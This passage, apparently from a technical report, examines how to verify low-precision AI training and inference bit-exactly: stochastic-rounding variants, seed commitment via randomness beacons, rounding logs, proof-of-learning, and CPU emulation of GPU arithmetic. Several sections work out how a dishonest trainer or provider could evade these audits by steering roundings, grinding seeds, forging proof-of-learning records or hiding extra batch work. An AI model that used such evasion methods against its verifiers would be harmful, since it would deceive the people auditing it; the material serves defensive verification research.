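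The variant matters even to a verifier who has the right random numbers. With three random bits, StochasticA and StochasticC round about 3% of bfloat16 values to different E4M3 numbers. With 16 random bits, they round about one FP32 value in 140,000 to different E4M3 numbers. El Arar and colleagues describe an AMD patent application in which the chip rounds the sum before truncating it, so the result could differ from plain truncation.

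The IEEE P3109 draft leaves open the number of random bits, the generator and the quality of the random numbers. A chip can conform to the draft without any stochastic rounding, because all the required operations round to nearest. Vendors may offer approximate versions of an operation if they declare how many representable values the result can be from the defined one. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) presents this measure as new. An approximate version that can be off by one representable value could return the wrong neighbour every time, so a verifier should not accept "P3109 stochastic rounding" as a full description of what the trainer ran.

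The draft still helps because, under its definitions, x, r, R and the variant determine each result exactly. A verifier who knows them can imitate the rounding of the trainer's chip in software, without having the chip. *Stochastic rounding*, a guide to the Python library gfloat, shows a function that takes the random bits and their number as inputs.

### Where the random bits come from

| Design | Source of the random bits | What a verifier needs |
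|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and AMD instructions, Intel patent application | The program passes them in | The generator, the seed and the bit layout |
| Graphcore chips | A generator on the chip, xoroshiro128+ | The generator's state and the order of operations |
| NVIDIA patent application | A generator that starts from the position of a block or layer | The generator and the numbering of positions |
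| Huawei proposal | The 14 lowest bits of the value itself | Identical values before rounding |
| Mellanox patent application | Logic gates that combine bits of the data in a network switch | Identical data in the switch |

Xoroshiro128+ updates its state each time it produces a number, so the random bits used to round a value depend on how many random numbers the processor has already used. On Graphcore chips, additions and multiplications can also round stochastically, so one extra operation can shift the random numbers used in every later operation. A verifier on a different chip would have to reproduce the original program's order of operations as well as its seed.

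El Arar and colleagues also count NVIDIA among the companies that draw random bits from the data. However, the NVIDIA application they describe seeds a generator with the position of the data, which would be the same in two honest runs.

If the random bits come from the data, a verifier doesn't need a committed seed. El Arar and colleagues call the Mellanox method "fully reproducible", which is true if the data matches in every bit. But honest runs on different chips usually differ in the lowest bits, which Huawei's method uses as random numbers.

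For example, suppose two runs reach values just above 1.0 that differ by one millionth, or about 8 FP32 spacings, and round them to a format with E5M2's precision. The lowest 14 bits of each value form a number R between 0 and 16,383, and R also differs by 8 between the runs. This shift changes the rounding of about one value in 2,000. For another one value in 2,000, R wraps around, for example from 16,380 to 4, so one run almost always rounds up and the other almost always rounds down.

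In total, about one value in 1,000 rounds differently. With a shared generator, it would be about one in 250,000.

Huawei's method does worse with bfloat16 inputs, where it has only two random bits. If the chip uses the two lowest bits as R in StochasticA, and the inputs differ by one bfloat16 spacing, the result changes at 11 of the 32 possible positions between two E5M2 numbers, or 34%. A shared generator would give about 3%. With Huawei's method, a small difference between honest runs therefore produces roughly the same mismatch rate as two independent generators.

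A trainer could also use this method to steer the rounding. Changing a value just above 1.0 by at most 0.2% can set its 14 lowest bits to any pattern. If the verifier tolerated changes of that size, the trainer could choose which way most values round without changing the seed.

### Why the same PyTorch seed gave different numbers

Srivastava and colleagues also found that the same seed can produce different random numbers on different GPU types. They trained with dropout, which sets random outputs of a layer to zero, and used the same seed and PyTorch version on every GPU. Five GPU types (T40, RTX 2080 Ti, V100, A40 and A100) produced identical random tensors up to 40,960 elements. At 40,961 elements, the T40's numbers differed from the others', and at 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti's did too.

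This happens because PyTorch generates large random tensors in parallel. The thresholds suggest that it assigns the random numbers to threads and that the thread count depends on the GPU. The RTX 2080 Ti has 4,352 cores, and its threshold of 69,632 elements is exactly 16 times that. By the same rule, the A40, with 10,752 cores, would diverge from the common sequence after 172,032 elements.

Srivastava and colleagues split each large request for random numbers into requests for at most 40,960 numbers and joined the results. They stress that both parties must agree on this change in advance or use an external source of random numbers. PyTorch's documentation guarantees the same numbers from a seed only "in the same environment", which an auditor with a different GPU does not have.

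The workaround is practical for dropout in a small model but awkward for rounding gradients. Rounding the 31 billion gradient values of one layer in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run would take about 750,000 requests per step. Both sides would also have to agree on how to split the tensor across GPUs, because the split affects which value gets which random number.

### One random number for each position

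A counter-based generator avoids both problems. It computes each random-looking number only from a key (the seed) and a counter, so the same key and counter always give the same number. A program can calculate the billionth number without calculating those before it, and thousands of threads can generate their numbers in any order. Philox, which many GPU libraries include, is a counter-based generator.

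The counter has to use the value's position in the full tensor, because a thread number or a position within one GPU's share would make the random numbers depend on the hardware again. The program can build the counter from the step, the tensor and the element's index. NVIDIA's 10-trillion-token run took about 1.7 million steps, so the step needs 21 bits, and the element's index in a tensor of 31 billion values needs 35. A 64-bit counter would leave 8 bits for the tensor, enough for 256 tensors in each step.

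This also makes it easier to check a run from the middle. The verifier loads the saved weights and needs only the seed and the step number to reproduce the random numbers. With a sequential generator, the trainer would have to save the generator's state for every processor at every checkpoint.

### What the trainer has to commit

The commitment has to fix everything that affects the direction of a rounding:

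- the generator, including the version and the number of scrambling rounds
- the seed, or the rule for deriving it
- the order in which the step, tensor and element form the counter, with element positions counted in the full tensor
- the random-bit width r, the rounding variant and the bits of the random word that each value uses
- the format of the value before rounding, and the rule for the block scale
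- the random signs of any Hadamard transforms, which need their own range of counters

The trainer should use one seed for the whole run and change only the counter. The verifier can then check most roundings against a single acceptable value. If the two sides' inputs differ by at most one millionth and the spacing is 0.5, as in E2M1 near 1, about one value in 250,000 still has two acceptable results. A dishonest trainer could choose between them for about 120,000 of one layer's 31 billion gradients, which could hide 15 kilobytes per step, compared with a limit of 3.9 gigabytes without a committed seed.

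### Trying many seeds

A fixed seed stops the trainer from choosing individual roundings, but the trainer may still choose the seed. It could try many seeds and keep the one that gives the result it prefers. Every result would pass the verifier's check, because the trainer ran the declared computation with the declared seed.

Choosing a single seed gives the trainer far less control than choosing each rounding freely. The earlier attack pushed 4,096 values by a total of about 1,024 spacings along a secret pattern. Picking the best of 1,000 seeds would push them about 85 spacings, and the best of a million about 127. A choice among a million seeds can also hide only 20 bits of information in the whole run. Srivastava and colleagues argue similarly that, with rounding logs, the trainer can select among honest outcomes but cannot build in an arbitrary property.

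Choosing a new seed at every step would be much more dangerous, because small pushes in the same direction add up. If the trainer tried ten seeds per step and kept the best, each step would move the chosen quantity by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations of the rounding noise. After 1,000 steps, the total would be about 1,500 standard deviations, compared with about 32 from honest noise. This would take up to ten times the normal computation, or less if the trainer redid only the backward pass or the rounding of one layer.

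### Who should choose the seed

The trainer can publish a hash of its seed before training. The hash proves that the seed did not change afterwards, but the trainer could have tested any number of seeds before publishing it. Testing seeds takes a lot of compute for a months-long run, since a seed's effect on the final model is hard to predict without running the training, but little for a fine-tuning run that takes an hour. A trainer could also publish many hashes and later reveal only the seed that worked best, so the verifier has to record every hash and link each one to a run.

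A seed from outside removes the chance to test seeds in advance. The parties could use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals:

1. The trainer publishes a hash of the data, the order of the batches, the starting weights, the code and the rounding rules. It also names a future beacon number that the service has not yet published.
2. The beacon publishes the number.
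3. The trainer and the verifier each hash the commitment together with the beacon number, which gives the seed.
4. The trainer starts training.

The trainer must commit the data before learning the seed. Otherwise it could try many batch orders with that seed and keep the best, which would give it as much choice as trying many seeds. When the data does not exist in advance, as in reinforcement learning, the trainer can commit it in stages and use a new beacon number to set the seed for each stage. Changing seeds this way is safe because the trainer does not choose them.

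| Source of the seed | Can the trainer test seeds before committing? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer publishes a hash of its own seed | Yes, as many as it can afford | The hash shows only that the seed stayed the same |
| Verifier sends a random number after the trainer commits the data | No | Outsiders cannot tell whether the verifier helped the trainer |
| Public beacon number after the trainer commits the data | No | The trainer can abandon a run and commit again |

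A number chosen by the verifier works well when one customer checks one provider, as in Token-DiFR. A beacon is better when several parties need to trust the result, because anyone can look up the number later.

Neither option prevents the trainer from starting over. It could commit to 100 versions of the data that differ only in a meaningless detail, wait for the beacon number, and train with whichever version gets the most useful seed. The verifier therefore has to accept only one commitment per run, registered before the beacon number appears. The trainer also has to report runs that it abandons. Hardware failures often stop honest runs, but they don't justify a new seed, because the trainer can restart from a saved checkpoint with the same one.

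## Recording rounding decisions during FP64 training

A committed seed fixes the random part of rounding, but two honest runs can still reach slightly different sums that fall on opposite sides of a rounding midpoint. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log where its own result would round the other way. With this log, training runs on three types of GPU produced bitwise identical weights.

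### Why rounding alone fails

The client wants a model in FP32, but the trainer runs each layer in FP64, a format with 53 significant bits. In both the forward and backward passes, it rounds each layer's output to FP32 before passing it on. Differences between GPUs begin in the last bits of the FP64 result, so rounding to FP32 erases nearly all of them.

A few differences between runs survive as rounding flips, where two runs round a value in different directions. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights. Each training step produced about 456 million rounded values, and about 25 of them flipped. When the researchers rounded without a log, these flips spread through later layers, and the weights of the two runs drifted apart.

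The auditor uses the log to correct each flipped rounding before the next layer starts, so every layer begins with the same inputs in both runs. The difference between the runs therefore never grows beyond what one layer creates.

### When the auditor should copy the trainer

Srivastava and colleagues distinguish three cases. In case A, the results from the trainer's and auditor's GPUs lie just on either side of the midpoint between two adjacent FP32 numbers. The GPUs round to different numbers, so the auditor should copy the trainer's rounding direction. In cases B and C, both GPUs round to the same number, and the auditor should keep its own result.

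Copying the trainer's rounding direction when both results already round to the same number can create an error. Suppose the trainer gets N + 0.01s and the auditor gets N − 0.01s, where N is a number in the rounded format and s is the gap between neighboring numbers. Both round to N, the trainer by rounding down and the auditor by rounding up. If the auditor copied the trainer's logged "down", it would get N − s instead.

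The trainer logs a rounding direction only if its result is further than a threshold τ from the number it rounds to. This distance is almost s/2 for a result near a midpoint, where s is the spacing between adjacent representable numbers, and almost zero for a result near a representable number. The trainer logs 0 for down, 2 for up and 1 ("ignore") otherwise.

If d is the largest difference between the two GPUs, the threshold τ must be at least d, or the error in the example above could occur. It must also be at most s/2 − d, or the trainer would leave some flips out of the log. Both conditions can hold only if d is at most s/4. Srivastava and colleagues state a looser condition, d < 2τ, but a trainer at N + 1.1τ and an auditor at N − 0.1τ would meet it and still end up with different numbers. In practice they used a quarter of an FP32 spacing as the upper limit on d, which is safe.

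A higher threshold means more "ignore" entries, which compress well. To find the highest one for a type of layer, the researchers used this procedure:

1. Run the layer on many random inputs on two types of GPU.
2. Keep the pairs of results that round in opposite directions to different numbers, and record how far each result is from the number it rounds to.
3. Search between s/4 and s/2 for the largest τ that does not exceed any recorded distance.

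| Layer | Threshold τ, in spacings | Share of values with a logged direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2D convolution | 0.305 | 39% |
| Linear | 0.465 | 7% |
| Batch normalisation | 0.499 | 0.2% |
| Layer normalisation | 0.499 | 0.2% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes values spread evenly between FP32 numbers. Convolutions add up many products, which probably explains their lower threshold. The procedure leaves no safety margin, so if an input causes a larger difference than any in the test, it could produce a flip that the trainer does not log. The auditor's weights would then differ from the trainer's, and an honest trainer would face a dispute.

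### Results on three types of GPU

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch for 100 passes over 50,000 small images. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. For every pairing of an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti, the two GPUs produced identical weights.

They also tried rounding more coarsely than FP32. In the next table, 31 bits means that the last bit of every FP32 number is zero, 30 bits means that the last two are zero, and so on. Each bit removed doubles the spacing between adjacent representable numbers.

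| Bits kept | ResNet-50, forward | ResNet-50, backward | GPT-2, forward | GPT-2, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| 31 | 6 | 6 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 29 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 28 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 27 and 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are the average number of corrections the auditor made per training step. By the flip rule, the count should halve with each bit removed. The ResNet-50 counts roughly follow this rule down to 29 bits. The researchers saw no flips at 26 bits, but the rule would give about 0.4 per step, or some 30,000 over the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-50 run, so a trainer should keep the log. Accuracy did not change, even at 26 bits, but coarser rounding made training slower.

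| Cost per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log with one byte per value | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log with five values packed into a byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Packed log after zip compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Packed and zipped log, rounding to 26 bits | 91 MB | 18 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s (1.2 times) | 11 s (1.4 times) |
| Auditor's time | 31 s (1.3 times) | 13.5 s (1.7 times) |

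The published timings do not include the precision of the run without rounding. A step on 64 small images took 24 seconds, which is very slow for FP32, so that run probably used FP64. The ratios would then include only the slowdown from rounding and logging, and the total slowdown compared with ordinary training would be much larger.

Cryptographic proofs take far longer still. Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes for a recent proof system to handle one training step of VGG-11, a smaller image model, compared with 6 seconds for their method. The proof (1.36 MB) and the log (1.2 MB) were about the same size.

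Based on the counts above, the auditor needs only about one log entry in 18 million for ResNet-50 and one in 4 million for GPT-2. The researchers' published percentages are two to three times lower than their counts imply. They name the log's storage requirements as the method's main limitation and suggest that better predictions of where GPUs will differ could reduce them.

### From FP64 and FP32 to FP32 and bfloat16

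Large language models take too much compute to train in FP64. But ordinary bfloat16 training already rounds from a higher precision, as the method requires, because the chip adds products in FP32 and then rounds the total to bfloat16. A trainer could log the direction of that rounding without extra high-precision arithmetic.

Flips would be far more common, as the following estimates for values just above 1.0 show.

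| Sum and stored format | Difference before rounding | Values that flip |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 to FP32, ResNet-50 | 0.000000000000007 (inferred) | 1 in 18 million |
| FP64 to FP32, GPT-2 | 0.00000000000003 (inferred) | 1 in 4 million |
| FP32 to bfloat16 | 0.000001 (assumed) | 1 in 7,800 |
| FP32 to bfloat16 | 0.000005 | 1 in 1,600 |

The first two differences follow from the measured flip rates and equal about 30 and 120 FP64 spacings. The last row uses a measured value. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that repeated runs of two PyTorch operations on an H100 differed by up to 0.0000034 and 0.0000050. These operations let parallel threads add in any order, so the figures do not directly measure the gap between two chips. They do suggest that 0.000001 may underestimate that gap for some operations.

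The published log has an entry for every value, so a higher flip rate barely affects its size. The number of values is the larger problem. The GPT-2 test processed 512 tokens per step, while NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 run processed six million. At that scale, one layer with 5,120 inputs and outputs produces about 31 billion values in each pass, and its packed log would take 12 GB per step. The model's weights are equivalent to about 450 such layers, so the whole log would take roughly 5 or 6 terabytes per step. Saving the weights and Adam's two running averages in FP32 would take 144 GB.

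A sparse log would be much smaller. If honest sums differ by at most 0.000001, only about one value in 3,900 lies close enough to a midpoint to need an entry. With good compression, each entry's position and rounding direction take about 14 bits, which comes to 28 MB for both passes of the layer and about 13 GB for the whole model. The trainer could also store nothing at first and, if its hardware and software repeat results exactly, re-run the steps the auditor selects and write their logs then.

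The trainer has to log every point where the program rounds a sum to bfloat16, including points inside combined routines such as FlashAttention. If the bfloat16 values match and both sides follow the same declared conversion rule, the FP8 or 4-bit values converted from them also match. The log would therefore also prevent the changes in block scale that alter many 4-bit values at once.

The method does not work with the narrow FP8 accumulators of Hopper chips. DeepSeek measured errors of nearly 2% with them, far larger than a quarter of a bfloat16 spacing, or about 0.2% just above 1.0. Two honest results could therefore be several bfloat16 numbers apart, and a record of "up" or "down" could not make them match. The trainer would have to run FP8 inputs through the more precise FP16 or bfloat16 instructions.

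### What a dishonest trainer can do with the log

Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use. The trainer can find the n values where the auditor's result lies close to a rounding midpoint, work out the 2^n models that different rounding choices would produce, and keep the one it prefers. They argue that this gives the trainer little power because n is small and every candidate still comes from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer cannot build in an arbitrary backdoor.

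They also compared the distances between models. Changing the order of the training data moved the weights by 133.2 and the outputs by 5.3, while changing the GPU type moved them by 1.1 and 0.26. They conclude that a client who would accept any data order is unlikely to reject a model that differs only in its rounding choices. But the 1.1 and 0.26 come from honest runs, and a trainer who chooses each rounding direction on purpose might move the model further, a question the researchers leave to future work.

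Over the whole run, 25 flips per step add up to about two million choices for ResNet-50, and 21 per step add up to about 45,000 for GPT-2. The trainer cannot compare all 2^45,000 possible GPT-2 models, but it can make the choices one at a time, all in a direction that suits it. In the large bfloat16 example, a single layer offers about 16 million choices per step, enough to hide 2 MB of data.

The effect on the model depends mainly on d, the difference between honest runs before rounding. If s is the spacing between adjacent representable values, the trainer has a choice of rounding direction for a share 2d/s of the values, and choosing moves each of them by s/2 on average compared with rounding to nearest. The trainer can therefore shift the values by d on average, whatever the spacing. When sums differ by 0.000001, the trainer gets about one choice in a vector of 4,096 bfloat16 values and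 can shift the vector by a total of about half a spacing. A trainer who freely picks the direction of every stochastic rounding can shift the same vector by about 2,048 spacings, or about 1,024 if they must also pass the verifier's statistical tests.

A coarser format divides the same total push among fewer, larger moves. If the program rounded the same sums directly to E2M1, where the spacing above 1 is 0.5, there would be 1/64 as many choices, and each would move a value 64 times as far.

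This estimate holds only if the auditor refuses to copy a direction when its own result is far from a midpoint. The published audit algorithm does not include this check. Whenever the trainer logs "up" or "down", the auditor ends up with the neighbour in that direction, so a dishonest trainer could choose the direction for all 456 million values in a ResNet-50 step. Adding the check would take little extra computation, because the auditor already has its own high-precision result. The auditor should copy a direction only when that result lies within d of a midpoint, and treat any other disagreement as evidence of cheating.

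### Proof-of-learning and its distance threshold

The best-known alternative accepts small differences between weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of the same name, in which the trainer saves its weights every k steps, along with the settings and a record of the data used in each step. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next k steps, and accepts them if the distance between its weights and the trainer's is below a threshold δ. The verifier can check only some of the steps, whereas the auditor in the logging method repeats the whole run.

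Proof-of-learning was originally meant to settle who had trained a model. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record for a stolen model would take at least as much computing as training it, and that the check tolerated differences in hardware and software. They had no formal proof that the check was secure. According to the cleverhans blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), the check's threshold is about 100 times smaller than the average distance between two models trained independently with the same data and settings.

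A forger who has only the final weights can exploit the threshold δ by inventing a series of earlier weights spaced so closely that each step is much smaller than δ. If the forger also finds data that produces almost no update, every step passes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack failed on one image task when the verifier made k and δ ten times smaller. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings.

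Noise between honest runs prevents the verifier from making δ very small. Fang and colleagues explain that this noise depends on the hardware, software and stage of training, and that nobody has a model precise enough to give the tightest safe threshold for each step. A constant δ is too loose for some steps. The verifier can reduce the noise by checking shorter stretches, but then the trainer has to save its weights more often. Srivastava and colleagues put the storage needed to save GPT-2's weights at 2.78 GB per step, more than 140 times the size of their log. Saving weights every 140 steps would take about as much storage as the log, but the verifier would have to accept 140 steps' worth of noise.

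The original method checked only the largest updates to save time, which also helped forgers. Fang and colleagues showed that a forger can make its valid steps the largest ones, so the verifier never checks the others.

They also tested a threshold that changes from step to step. The verifier rejects a step if the trainer's update and the verifier's differ by more than the size of the smaller one. This stopped all the attacks known at the time, although they could not prove that it would stop future ones. The rule would wrongly reject some honest FP16 runs, because if an overflow makes only one of the two runs skip a step, that run's update is zero and the rule allows no difference.

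*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two unsolved problems for proof-of-learning: making it practical for the amount of computing large models now need, and making it robust against forgers. Coarse formats make the second problem harder because δ then has to cover larger differences between honest runs.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later projects avoid the log by making the arithmetic reproducible. Badash and colleagues, who include Srivastava and Boneh, say that logging takes a lot of storage. They reproduce the arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores in software, so that an auditor who knows which GPU the trainer used can repeat the GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. In 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, every result matched in every bit. They have not yet connected this software to a complete model, and they leave convolutions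 and attention for later work.

*Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations on all hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Gensyn used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which took 28 days of computing on 48 H100s. The matrix multiplications in the model's layers used INT8, and the program stored the weights in bfloat16. Anyone can replay a single step without a rounding log, on one consumer GPU or an ordinary processor, and compare the result with the published hash.

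This makes training slower. On one machine with eight GPUs, the reproducible INT8 program was 6.8 times slower than an optimised PyTorch program in bfloat16, and a reproducible bfloat16 version was 12.2 times slower. On six machines, the gap for the INT8 program narrowed to 5.2 times, mainly because communication slowed PyTorch more. Hashing the model's state added about six seconds to each step, which otherwise took about 22 seconds. After 400 billion tokens, the INT8 model's training loss was also about 0.2 higher than that of a PyTorch model trained in bfloat16 on the same data.

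Donaghy and colleagues avoided stochastic rounding, which they consider compatible with exact reproduction only if a counter-based generator supplies the random numbers. When low-precision weights made training unstable, they recalculated the INT8 scales from the current weights at every step. This took about 2% of the step time and needed no random numbers.

*Training Witnesses* (2026), a checking protocol from the same month, also depends on exact arithmetic. It defines a training step as invalid if the recorded weights differ at all from the result of the declared computation. If an honest trainer and verifier used different chips, a single flip would make the step invalid unless they used reproducible operations or a log.

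## Bit-exact re-execution of low-precision inference

RepOps gets identical bits by replacing the provider's usual GPU programs. In June 2026, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that inference usually doesn't need this, because most of the apparent randomness in a language model's outputs is determined by settings that providers don't record. If providers recorded them, a verifier could reproduce every bit and wouldn't need to allow for differences between honest runs.

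### The tests and the INT4 exception

Cankaya found that repeated runs matched in every bit when the chip, the software and kernel, the parallel set-up and the batch size stayed the same. The tests ran unmodified copies of vLLM and the Hugging Face software on rented NVIDIA GPUs, with the libraries' deterministic settings switched off. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in bfloat16, FP8, INT8 and INT4. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long, and runs that generated text all used the same tokens.

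Some INT4 models were the exception. Cankaya traced the problem in Qwen3-8B, compressed to 4 bits with a method called GPTQ, to an older kernel that vLLM falls back on when it runs without its Marlin kernel. With Marlin, every run gave the same bits. The older kernel uses atomic additions, so it adds partial sums in the order the threads finish, which depends on memory delays, clock speed and temperature. Two partial sums give the same total in either order, but eight can combine in 20,160 different ways, and no one can predict from the recorded settings which one occurs. The same model also ran deterministically with another compression method, AWQ, so the 4-bit format itself does not cause the problem.

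Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 produced identical bits, and the A100 cards also matched one another. The A40 differed from the A100, although NVIDIA sells both as Ampere chips, so a record has to name the exact GPU model. Placing whole layers on one, two or four GPUs did not change the bits, and neither did the text of the other sequences in a batch. The number of other sequences usually did change them, except for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. With prompts that long, a provider could add undeclared sequences to a batch without changing the bits of the declared ones.

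### Which settings matter most

Cankaya also measured whether a verifier with a different chip would notice a wrong setting. The next table compares A100 and H100 runs. Each figure is the difference between two runs with different settings, divided by the difference that the two chips cause on their own. A value near 1 means the chip difference hides the setting.

| Setting that differed | Processing a prompt | Generating tokens |
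|---|---|---|
| INT4 method (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size (1 to 17) | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPUs sharing each layer (1, 2 or 4) | 0.90 | not measured |

Cankaya's rough ranking puts number format and quantisation first, then the attention implementation, then the chip model. Batch size, the number of GPUs sharing a layer, and the choice between single-pass and token-by-token processing come last.

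A verifier whose tolerance covers the difference between an A100 and an H100 therefore also accepts any change in the bottom three rows. One of these changes is a larger batch, which a provider would use to hide extra work. An exact comparison can detect the larger batch if the extra sequences change even one bit.

### Predicting every rounding on a CPU

A verifier who lacks the provider's chip can imitate it in software. Cankaya's emulator runs on an ordinary processor and works as follows:

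1. It multiplies matrices with the alignment and truncation rules of the chosen chip's tensor cores, adding the tiles in the same order as the GPU kernel.
2. It rounds to bfloat16 wherever the GPU writes a result to memory.
3. It looks up exponentials, reciprocals and square roots in stored tables. NVIDIA chips approximate these functions and can miss the correctly rounded FP32 result by two spacings, so Cankaya ran the GPU instructions on every possible input and saved the answers. The table for exponentials takes 4 gigabytes.
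4. It copies the compiler's shortcuts. For example, the compiler sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.
5. It looks up which kernel cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library, would choose for each matrix shape. Cankaya built this catalogue once per chip by querying the library.

Cankaya tested the emulator on the blocks of Qwen3-4B in bfloat16. For the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, it matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 in every value. For the attention block, the published results are for the A100, where none of 71 million values differed at 4,000 tokens. The emulator also matched the A100 on a pass through the whole model, with prompts of 32 and 250 tokens. On the H100 with a 100-token prompt, 37.9% of the values in one multiplication differed, because cuBLAS selected a proprietary kernel that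 Cankaya had not modelled. The emulator matched the H100 again from 250 tokens upwards.

These tests also measured how much honest runs on one chip can differ when they use different libraries. The next table compares cuBLAS with CUTLASS, another NVIDIA library, on an L40 with a 256-token prompt and identical bfloat16 inputs.

| Step in the feed-forward block | Values that differ |
|---|---|
| First multiplication (gate) | 37.3% |
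| Second multiplication (up) | 37.0% |
| Activation function applied to the gate values | 26.6% |
| Product of those values and the up values | 48.2% |
| Third multiplication (down) | 71.0% |
| Sum with the residual stream | 42.1% |

Most of the differing values are one or two bfloat16 spacings apart. The last multiplication spreads the mismatches. Adding the result to the residual stream then removes about 40% of them, probably because the sum is larger and so has coarser spacing.

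The 37% rate in the first row is far above the one in 7,800 in the earlier worked example. By the flip rule, it means that the two sums typically differed by more than a third of a bfloat16 spacing before the final rounding. Reordering additions in an FP32 accumulator rarely causes a gap that large, so one of the kernels probably rounds partial sums to a narrower format. At 8,000 tokens, the first two multiplications matched exactly because cuBLAS chose a different kernel.

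Badash and colleagues independently found that their tensor-core software also matched on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, in FP16 and FP8 as well as bfloat16.

The emulator is also limited to NVIDIA chips, although researchers have mapped the arithmetic of AMD's matrix units in the same way. It handles dense models, but most leading models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but did not emulate the model. The emulator does not cover the backward pass in training, where some attention and normalisation kernels still use atomic additions.

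### The cost of checking a sample

A verifier does not have to re-run everything. If a provider misreports a share p of its answers and the verifier checks k answers at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 96%, however many answers the provider produces. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and answers that average 6,000 tokens including their prompts, Cankaya estimates that three server CPUs could do the arithmetic in a day. Emulation would need at least ten times as many, so about 30 CPUs, though the tenfold factor is a guess.

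Cankaya estimates that 32,000 answers of 100,000 tokens each would need 275 CPUs, assuming the CPUs run at full speed. At the 60% of full speed used for the smaller estimate, the answers would need about 460 CPUs, or 4,600 with the tenfold overhead.

The 96% also assumes that the 3,200 answers are independent, but in Cankaya's estimate they come from 50 batches of 64. If a provider hides extra sequences in one batch in 1,000, it affects every answer in that batch, so checking 50 batches would catch it only about 5% of the time. The verifier should pick one answer from each of 3,200 batches. On a dense model this takes no more computation, because the text of the other sequences does not affect the result.

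The provider only needs to store a hash of the final hidden state at the last token of a long sequence, not the model's intermediate values, because nearly every earlier rounding feeds into that state.

### What the provider has to record

Cankaya lists five items:

- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the format that the provider runs
- how the GPUs divide the model, separately for processing prompts and generating tokens
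- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every pass through the model

Only the batch size changes between passes, and recording it takes one integer. If the server mixes prompt processing and generation in one pass, the provider must also record each sequence's length and phase.

Some servers need a longer record for bit-exact re-execution. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, choose their kernels. The batch can determine how many pieces the attention kernel splits a sequence into, which settings a mixture-of-experts kernel uses, and how the GPUs add up their partial results. Reusing stored results from an earlier request with the same opening also changes how the server groups the additions. Changing only the load on SGLang changed the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 790 of 1,319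 school mathematics problems, and the final answer to 33 of them.

Re-execution may also need the FP8 scales if they are calculated during the run. With one scale per tensor, the largest value in the batch sets the scale for every request, so the text of other people's requests affects the answer. This did not happen in Cankaya's tests. The provider could log the scale, at four bytes per tensor, or use a fixed scale or a separate scale for each token, as Xin and colleagues recommend.

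Developers use stochastic rounding mainly in training. A provider that used it for inference would also have to record the seed and rounding rules that a trainer commits, and which operations round stochastically. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) describes an emulator in which a program can switch the precision, rounding mode and generator state before and after each layer, so the software version alone does not determine how a value rounds.

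The order of the random numbers also matters, because if the server draws them in sequence for the whole batch, a request gets different numbers whenever its place in the batch changes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem for token sampling by attaching the generator's state to the request instead of the batch position.

For rounding, numbering the random draws by token position, operation and element would work better than numbering them by request. Two requests with the same opening would then round it identically, so the server could still reuse stored results. Emulating this would need little compute, because the rounding decision takes about 25 vector operations in the 2026 emulator, less than 1% of the work of adding 4,096 products.

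The number of GPUs can also determine which values the program rounds. In the training runs of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each group of GPUs stochastically rounds its own mixture-of-experts gradients to bfloat16, exchanges them, and adds them in FP32. A verifier who divided the same batch among a different number of groups would round different partial gradients, and so would not reproduce the result even with the right seed.

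### Kernels that ignore the batch

A provider can shorten the record by using batch-invariant kernels, which produce the same bits for a sequence whatever else is in its batch. Thinking Machines' kernels use one configuration for every matrix size. For attention, they split the stored results into pieces of a fixed length, so 1,000 entries become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. An ordinary kernel might instead make four pieces of 250 and change the number of pieces with the load.

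In a test with Qwen3-235B, sending the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers with ordinary kernels. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels took 42 seconds to serve 1,000 requests with Qwen3-8B, compared with 26 seconds for standard vLLM.

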